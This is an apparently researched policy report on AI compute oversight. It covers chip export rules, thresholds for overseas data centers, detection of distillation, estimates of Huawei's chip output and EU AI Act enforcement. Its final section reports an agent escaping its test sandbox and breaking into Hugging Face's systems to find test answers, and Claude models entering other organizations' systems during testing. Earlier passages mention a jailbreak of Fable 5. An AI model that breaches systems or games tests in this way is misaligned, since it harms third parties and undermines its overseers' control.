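Even at peak speed, they could do only about 10²⁵ operations. A satellite analyst looking at the same building wouldn't know that the customer existed. The provider can also cut off access immediately, which a chip seller normally can't do.

A cloud provider's bill doesn't show whether the customer was training a model. To find out, the provider would have to examine patterns of activity on the machines. Tang and Tran's working group was more cautious about this than about location checks because of the threat to privacy. The name on the account may also be misleading, since Chinese users have reportedly hidden their identities by renting through intermediaries in countries with weak rules.

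Customers can also split a job to avoid being reported. If a rule requires providers to report anyone renting 2,000 chips, a customer could rent 200 from each of ten providers, and none would notice anything unusual. Members of the working group suggested that thresholds might have to be ten times lower to catch this. Providers would then have to compare payment details and login times across accounts, and would collect more data about universities and startups that have done nothing wrong. Other members replied that the largest training runs use so much more compute than ordinary research that most customers could still fall below a well-chosen threshold.

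Splitting a training run across distant data centers also slows it, because data moves more slowly between them than inside one building. Newer training methods may reduce this slowdown.

### The 2026 rule on data centers in third countries

In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but the rule didn't expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centers there provided computing power to Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips themselves.

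On November 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule that now requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries, wherever they are. The bureau will decide applications case by case. A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary.

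The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic, this is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to 750. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take slightly over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. They would draw less than 1 MW, whereas satellites reliably detect data centers at about 10 MW. If companies comply, Washington will learn about foreign projects less than a tenth the size of those it could expect to find by satellite.

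Much of the information will come from checks that companies make on each other. A chip exporter must find out who a data center's customers are and who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the US Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters to keep records of the data center's own customer checks. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also presumes that an exporter in this position knows of a violation, so exporters can't protect themselves by not asking.

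Even some of the exemptions produce records. The exemption for American companies in the five named countries applies only if the supplier sends the bureau detailed monthly reports. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement.

The rule covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Thailand starts serving a Chinese AI developer above the threshold next year, it will need a license even if another company imported the chips. Data centers that already do this have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Their applications could give the US government its first systematic list of Chinese companies' large rentals abroad.

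Some operators may prefer not to apply. The bureau maintains, in an interpretation that surprised many lawyers, that renting to Chinese companies already broke the 2023 rule in some cases, for example when a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power. It encourages violators to report themselves. An operator that does so would give the government useful information but might also be admitting to an offense.

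A developer could also still stay under the threshold by splitting its rentals among operators. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that are "linked", meaning they share work as a unified whole. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and have access to 3,500, nearly five times the threshold. If the developer linked the data centers itself, the rule might apply, but the operators might not know about the link.

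The bureau may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. It previously advised that providing computing power was a service it couldn't control, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. The Remote Access Security Act would have settled the question by extending export controls to cloud services. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law when the bureau acted, WilmerHale notes. The AI Overwatch Act now contains provisions on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centers, and Nvidia supports giving the rule a basis in legislation. A successful lawsuit before Congress passes such legislation could cut off much of the new information.

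Host countries also want this information. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the data centers on its territory, but Nvidia, an American company, knows more than the Malaysian government about who bought the chips in them. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, and has said that data centers in the country will have to report their chip imports and power use.

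### How model providers detect distillation

A company that offers a closed model through its own service can see the questions that users send. Records of these questions have become a source of information about how Chinese developers work. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published a joint advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on the outputs of American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, through millions of requests.

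American developers don't offer their services in China, so the six companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide their origin. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, software switched the requests to another.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the patterns that can give such a campaign away:

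- an account that is busy day and night, with none of the pauses of a human user
- a new subscription that reaches its maximum usage almost immediately
- groups of accounts that behave in a coordinated way
- sudden changes in the data that identify the user

Each pattern has innocent explanations. Many companies now run AI agents around the clock, and a large customer may open a hundred accounts on the same day. The evidence is stronger when several patterns occur together and the questions look like training material, such as thousands of similar problems, each with a request for step-by-step reasoning.

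The requests can also reveal what a developer is working on, in detail that satellite images and benchmarks would not provide. According to the advisory, DeepSeek sought help with legal tasks and creative writing, while Moonshot focused on software engineering and mathematics. MiniMax allegedly used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software development and tried to trick it into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

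The advisory is less convincing as proof. It names the models and skills involved in each campaign, but its accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot don't include the logs or account records an outsider would need to check them. Some of its dates also conflict. It says DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 had come out in January 2025. The claim can't be right as written, though the agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 or combined several campaigns.

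Usage records also can't have been the only evidence. One of the models Moonshot allegedly used, GPT-oss-20b, is open-weight, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without OpenAI knowing. The agencies' judgment that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns must also rest on something other than customer accounts, perhaps intelligence they can't publish.

The records also don't show how much the distillation helped. The advisory calls it the core of the companies' development strategy and says DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. That objection is fair, but an American provider can count only the answers it sent. It can't see how many of them DeepSeek used or how well the model would have done without them.

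When reporters asked about the ten-country agreement against theft and smuggling, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Her answer didn't address whether the six companies did what the agencies allege.

The agencies advise providers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, or to switch them to a weaker model without telling them. This could protect American developers, but it could also mislead foreign governments that test closed models. A government institute that sends thousands of difficult questions from several accounts could look like a distiller. Unless it tells the developer who it is, it may evaluate a weaker model than it intended.

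### What stays with the supplier

American suppliers have their complete sales lists, cloud bills and users' questions every day. The US government automatically receives only a small part of what they know, through license applications and, under the new rule, monthly reports. It can see chip locations during an audit and demand further records in an investigation, but it first needs a reason to look.

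A supplier may not understand what its records mean. A cloud company might mistake a shell company with a Chinese owner for an ordinary Singaporean customer, while an intelligence agency would recognize it. Anthropic can see the requests a group sends to Claude but not those it sends to GPT. The three agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records. Nvidia is setting up a national security team, including former government staff, to work with the intelligence community.

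These exchanges depend partly on goodwill, and suppliers have commercial reasons to be selective. A company gains from reporting distillation because distillation helps its Chinese competitors, but it may lose sales by reporting a suspicious chip buyer. Washington is therefore likely to hear more about distillation than about suspicious buyers unless the law requires companies to report both. In the dispute over chip tracking, for example, Nvidia's industry association objected publicly, and Foster learned only from private conversations that tracking was feasible.

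## What is lost from view when a country builds its own chips and software?

When Huawei designs a chip, a Chinese factory makes it and a Chinese cloud company installs it, American suppliers have no records of the chip, no foreign government licenses its sale, and no foreign technician repairs it. The US government could require Nvidia to build a location check into its chips, but it can't require this of Huawei. If a developer trains a model on Huawei's chips inside China, every company that knows about the training run is under the Chinese government's jurisdiction.

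China is replacing foreign products at several levels. *Full Stack* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, lists the main Chinese alternatives. Outsiders lose more information when China switches to some of these than to others.

| Product | Usual foreign supplier | What the supplier can learn | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia | Buyers, serial numbers, repairs | Huawei Ascend, Cambricon, Biren |
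| Software for programming the chips | Nvidia (CUDA) | Downloads, bug reports | Huawei's CANN |
| Frameworks for building models | Meta (PyTorch), Google (TensorFlow) | Very little, since anyone can copy them | Huawei's MindSpore, Baidu's PaddlePaddle |
| Cloud services | American cloud companies | Customers and their usage | Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud |

### From export controls to Chinese chips

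The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed within the limits. The first were the A800 and H800, followed by the H20 after the United States restricted those two in 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States blocked it as well in April 2025. In December 2024, the United States had also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needed to get from South Korea to make its own AI chips.

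The Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip in July 2025. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. The regulator also asked for supporting documents and cited Chinese laws on data security and personal information, according to the official account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts in saying Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also pointed to lawmakers in Washington who wanted tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

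Beijing blocked imports of the H20 later that year. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Reuters's two sources didn't know whether the guidance applied nationwide. It could affect many data centers, because most in China have received some state money. It may also make older sales records a less accurate guide to who has the chips, since removed chips can go to buyers unknown to the original seller.

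Washington then offered the more powerful H200. The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* reports that both governments had approved exports by April 2026 but still disagreed about the conditions of sale. The American conditions included identifying the chips' users, and this requirement may have been one of the obstacles.

In June, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that H200 shipments had still not begun. It also described an early draft plan, which could change, to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had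 announced the same total in January 2025, but the 80% target still rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. If the plan goes ahead, American record-keeping rules will cover neither the chips nor the operators.

DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips has been slow. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek optimized its next major release, V4, for Huawei's chips, and after the launch in April 2026 ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about orders. But this was mainly for inference. In November, iXBT's *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) reported a plan to use the Ascend 950 for V5's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. V5 would be DeepSeek's first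 major model to start its training on Huawei hardware, and such a run inside China would leave no record with a foreign chip or cloud supplier.

### What outsiders can still count

ChinaTalk estimated a separate range for the compute China gets from each source. The width of each range roughly indicates how well outsiders can see that source.

| Source of compute | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
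|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue. Chinese-made chips are harder to count, but much easier than smuggled ones. A government that blocks a chip sale therefore loses some precision in its count if the buyer turns to a domestic supplier, and much more if the buyer turns to a smuggler.

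The range for Chinese chips is probably as narrow as it is because many of them contained foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the processors through an intermediary, in breach of US export controls, so TSMC's records named the wrong customer. Once the scheme came to light, analysts could estimate how many processors Huawei had obtained. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a figure of more than 2 million from government sources, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number above 2.9 million. The latter also counts 13 million stacks of foreign memory, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up these stockpiles in 2026. After that, analysts will have fewer foreign sales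 to work from.

Some purchases of chipmaking machines will still show up in suppliers' accounts. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond chips on top of each other, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, which fits Huawei's plan to start stacking its processors. But EV Group, whose machines matter even more for that plan, is privately owned and publishes no accounts.

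Memory smuggling is much harder to measure. Two distributors of Samsung's memory publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that sudden increases come from restricted sales to China. Epoch AI converts the extra revenue into gigabytes of memory by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. An extra $10 million would represent about 670,000 gigabytes, enough for roughly 5,200 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative, since a distributor's revenue can rise for many other reasons.

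Several Chinese chip designers have disclosed shipments in company reports, often because they want to sell shares. Iluvatar, for example, had shipped about 53,000 AI chips by June 2025. Huawei, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power in ChinaTalk's domestic total, isn't listed on any stock exchange. It publishes a good deal about its plans, including a chip roadmap it presented at an engineering conference in 2026, but not the network measurements that would show how well thousands of its chips work together.

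Chinese developers also disclose some information voluntarily. At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips, along with live operating figures. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that each card in one type of machine earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. The machine uses the Ascend 950DT, so outsiders now know that this chip, which was due in the last quarter of 2026, is in service. The per-card figures don't show how many cards DeepSeek has.

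### Estimating output from a factory

Epoch AI can work backward from the revenue TSMC reports for each manufacturing process, but an analyst studying Huawei's chips has to start with the factory.

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on a round silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. Each piece is called a die, and the yield is the share of dies that work. An Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 mm² each. For a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, a standard approximation of the number of dies is:

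πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term allows for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. With a 300 mm wafer, this gives 106 − 26, or about 80 dies.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. They expect Huawei's Ascend AI chips to need at most 20,000 of these, since SMIC also makes smartphone processors and chips for other customers. The yield, or share of chips that work, is also uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* cites a press report that SMIC had raised it from 20% to 40% for Ascends, while Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives only 20% for Cambricon's chips. Some chips also fail when the factory joins the dies and memory. Wccftech reports that about 75% of Ascend 910Cs survive this step.

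Suppose SMIC has 50,000 wafers a month, gives a fifth of them to Ascends and achieves a yield of 30%. If it made only 910Cs, its annual output would be:

10,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies × 0.30 ÷ 2 dies per chip × 0.75 = 1,080,000 chips

Changing the assumptions within plausible limits gives very different answers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers per month | 45,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
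| Share used for Ascends | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Yield | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 910Cs per year | 324,000 | 1,080,000 | 2,880,000 |

The high estimate is almost nine times the low one. Capacity accounts for a factor of only 1.3, and outsiders can estimate it from machine sales and building size. Yield accounts for a factor of 2 and the share used for Ascends for a factor of 3.3, and both are known mainly to SMIC and its customers. A design change can also mislead analysts. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm², and about 143 such dies fit on a wafer.

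Memory supply narrows the range of plausible output, because a processor is useless without memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026. Only 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 would use a slower kind that Chinese companies can make in quantity, and the rest would depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. The total matches one that the Wall Street Journal reported from Huawei's plans.

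The US government's published estimate for 2025 was much lower than the ones that followed. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later Patel and colleagues put the figure at 805,000, and Epoch AI puts it at 800,000. Kessler may have left out chips that used TSMC's dies. The two higher estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI uses some data from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. Estimates for 2024 show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends of all types.

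Even with errors of this size, Huawei's output is clearly far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to equal 23 million. If Huawei's output were at the top of Epoch's range and Nvidia's at the bottom, Huawei's would still be only 6% of Nvidia's. But a secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 11% of Huawei's output for the year, which is too little to notice in estimates this rough.

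### Selling chips or withholding them

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued to President Trump and his cabinet that keeping China's AI industry dependent on American hardware is good for the United States. Dependence gives Washington leverage, because it can cut off the supply, and gives American companies information about their Chinese customers.

In October 2022 the United States forced American makers of chipmaking machines to pull their engineers out of China's advanced chip factories. Their foreign competitors had to remove only staff with US passports. According to Rhodium Group, those competitors argued that if they also stopped servicing machines, they would no longer see how Chinese factories use them or how quickly production is improving. They also expected Chinese engineers, many already trained on the machines, to take over the work. The companies earn money from servicing, so they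 have a financial interest in continuing it, and what their engineers see helps a government only if the companies pass it on.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly against the controls. It says the race they encourage is making American development more secretive, so other governments, including allies, find it harder to judge how close the leading developers are to very powerful systems.

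Supporters of denial argue that keeping Chinese chip production low is worth having a less clear picture of it, and they point to the difference in hardware. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the H200 is far better for training than any other chip available in China, and cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, largely because export controls keep the best machines and memory out of China. Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, that is more computing power than ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country.

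The claim that outsiders can count legal sales has held up well, as ChinaTalk's narrow range of estimates suggests. But Washington probably could not get this information back just by offering to sell again, because China would also have to be willing to buy. Nvidia says its share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero. American controls started the decline, but Beijing blocked the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale, and the H200 then went unshipped for months.

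There is good evidence that denying China foreign technology has slowed its chip production, but forecasts of how much have been poor. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign memory. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed a chip that uses slower memory for the part of inference where memory speed matters least, and that chip makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

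The effect on models is less clear. Chinese chips may be three or four years behind, but in government tests the best Chinese models were only four to eight months behind. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with rented and smuggled American chips, and allegedly by distilling American models. Renting, smuggling and distillation are all harder to monitor than ordinary sales.

No test has shown that denying China American chips slows it by enough to justify the lost information. It is hard to see how one could, because there is no common unit for comparing a year's delay with a wider error in an estimate. China might also have replaced American chips without any controls. Patel and colleagues think Beijing wants control of every layer from silicon to models. If so, denial only hastened a loss of information that was coming anyway.

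How much the missing information matters depends partly on what a government wants it for. If it only wants to stay ahead, it can tolerate estimates that differ ninefold, because Huawei is far behind Nvidia at either end of the range. If it wants to be able to verify a limit on AI training one day, it will need to know how many chips exist, and every year of unrecorded production makes them harder to count.

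### Why a buyer may distrust a monitored chip

China's regulator had a commercial reason to raise doubts about the H20, since Huawei could win the sales that Nvidia lost. The doubts were still reasonable, because an H20 has tens of billions of transistors and depends on software that Nvidia controls. Tests can miss a backdoor in such a chip, as they can in an AI model.

The buyer also has to consider what Washington may demand later. Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips, and one member wants chips that won't run without a valid license. Even a simple location check could reveal to a rival where China's military data centers are. If the same channel could carry a shutdown command, a government might use it in a crisis, when the buyer needed the chips most.

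Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes a similar argument from the seller's side. Its example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and people trusted it less because the government had access. Nvidia concludes that a secret way in for one government gives everyone else a way in too. It distinguishes such hardware from optional software that customers know about and control. But in November 2026 Nvidia made its tracking software mandatory for many foreign cloud companies, which may make its earlier assurances less persuasive in Beijing.

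A manufacturer might reduce the distrust by putting the location check in a small separate device and publishing its complete design, so that buyer and seller could both confirm that the device had no other function. To check that the factory had followed the design, the two sides could choose finished devices at random and cut them open together. If 1% of the devices contained an unwanted circuit, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only one in 10,000 did, the chance would be 3%. Joint inspection would therefore be better at finding a shutdown switch in every device than a bug planted in a few.

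This calculation assumes that inspectors would recognize an unwanted circuit, which remains unproven for advanced chips. Even if the device were open to inspection, the processor beside it would still be closed, and the buyer was originally worried about the processor. Letting a rival inspect the processor would reveal Nvidia's most valuable designs.

If China agreed to location checks on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei would have to build the checks in, and the United States would have to trust the result. The more China relies on its own chips, the more the United States would need an inspection method that both sides accept.

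## What can regulators do when the models they depend on are made abroad?

China's regulators have jurisdiction over the companies that design Huawei's chips and those that train models on them. Most other governments lack jurisdiction over the developers of the models their citizens use, because American companies make the best closed models and Chinese companies make the best open-weight ones. These governments can set conditions for entering their markets, ask developers for voluntary access, or try to replace foreign products with their own. The EU has mainly set market conditions, while Britain has mainly relied on voluntary access. In 2026, decisions in Washington interrupted both governments' access to models.

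### How the EU AI Act applies to foreign developers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, in the text published by ETO Agora, covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would pass that threshold in about three days, so the rules apply to many models besides the most advanced.

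Before offering such a model in the EU, a developer based elsewhere must appoint an authorized representative there. According to The Art of Service's summary, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation and keeps a copy available to the AI Office for ten years. The AI Office can therefore request the documentation from someone within EU jurisdiction, even if the developer is in California.

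The developer must also describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect them from attackers. *EU AI Act*, an online compliance guide, puts the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. The news site Arab48 (2026) points out that publishing the weights of such a model doesn't exempt its developer. The duties began on August 2, 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026.

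*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's new powers under the EU AI Act. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if its panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

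The office can also interview a developer's staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Together, interviews and whistleblower reports could reveal how a developer trained and tested a model, which satellites and benchmarks cannot.

The office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the recipients, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training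 data nor joined the office's informal talks. Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. The formal requests got the attention of companies that had ignored informal letters, but the office still has to judge whether the answers are true. It added 38 people in July. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

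### Models that stay off the European market

If a developer never offers a model in the EU, the rules for general-purpose models don't apply to it. The developer doesn't have to provide documents, and the AI Office can't threaten to withdraw the model from the market. Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that the Act's definition also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A laboratory's strongest model may spend months in that category.

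Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers foreign providers of AI systems, meaning products built on models, when people in the EU use the output, so a company can't necessarily avoid the Act by running its service from Virginia. A developer that keeps one model out of Europe also usually wants to sell others there, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

A restricted release, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected companies, falls between these cases because the model is neither on general sale nor used only for experiments. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the European Parliament on May 6 that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction in August in order to operate in the EU. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli hoped the company would comply if and when it released Mythos to the public.

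### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. UK AISI tested it. The European Commission held four or five meetings with the company, but European authorities could not test the model, The Decoder reported in May.

One possible reason Anthropic did not give the EU AI Office access to Mythos is the office's reputation. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), called the office "an unknown quantity" and said UK AISI had a proven record. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, adds that laboratories are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. A company gets free advice when UK AISI finds a weakness, but the AI Office could use the same finding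 against it. The White House also opposed wider access to Mythos, however, so Anthropic's preferences may not have decided the matter.

OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, Politico reported on May 11. In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and months of negotiation began over the kind of access.

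A US executive order of June 2 then set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers show their most capable models to the US government before any other partner. The threshold for which models qualify is classified. On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for approved partners.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards, had prompted the directive. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic then found it could get the same exploit from every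 other model it tried. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the directive denied foreigners little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

More than 100 American and allied security experts signed a letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. On June 30 Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American government bodies and partners, and the next day it re-released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards. ENISA was still waiting for access on July 1, when the Commission said Anthropic's offer had not "concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The European Parliament held a hearing on July 14, 19 days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

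ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Anthropic had already launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that neither ENISA nor UK AISI received the new version. This was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for this, but nobody has confirmed it.

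Two weeks later the White House did make such a request. On September 24 Politico reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given, "because they're American companies". On October 11 the Telegraph reported that Washington had changed its mind (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

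The US government used a voluntary preview, a binding order and an informal request within four months. The informal request had no published legal basis, yet British access stopped for 17 days. A developer with American offices, staff and government contracts has strong reasons to comply with such a request.

Nobody has yet tested what would happen if the AI Office ordered an evaluation under Article 92 while Washington barred foreigners from using the same model. The developer would have to defy one government or stop selling the model in Europe. It would probably leave the European market rather than defy Washington, which can restrict it everywhere. The AI Office would then have used its strongest threat without learning anything about the model.

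### The investigation of escaped agents

A separate dispute concerns models still in testing. On July 9, an OpenAI agent taking a hacking test escaped its test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems.

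In October the AI Office asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

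Even if the courts accept that argument, it would help the EU only after something had gone wrong. The AI Office would have no right to ask about an unreleased model that stayed in its test environment, however capable it was.

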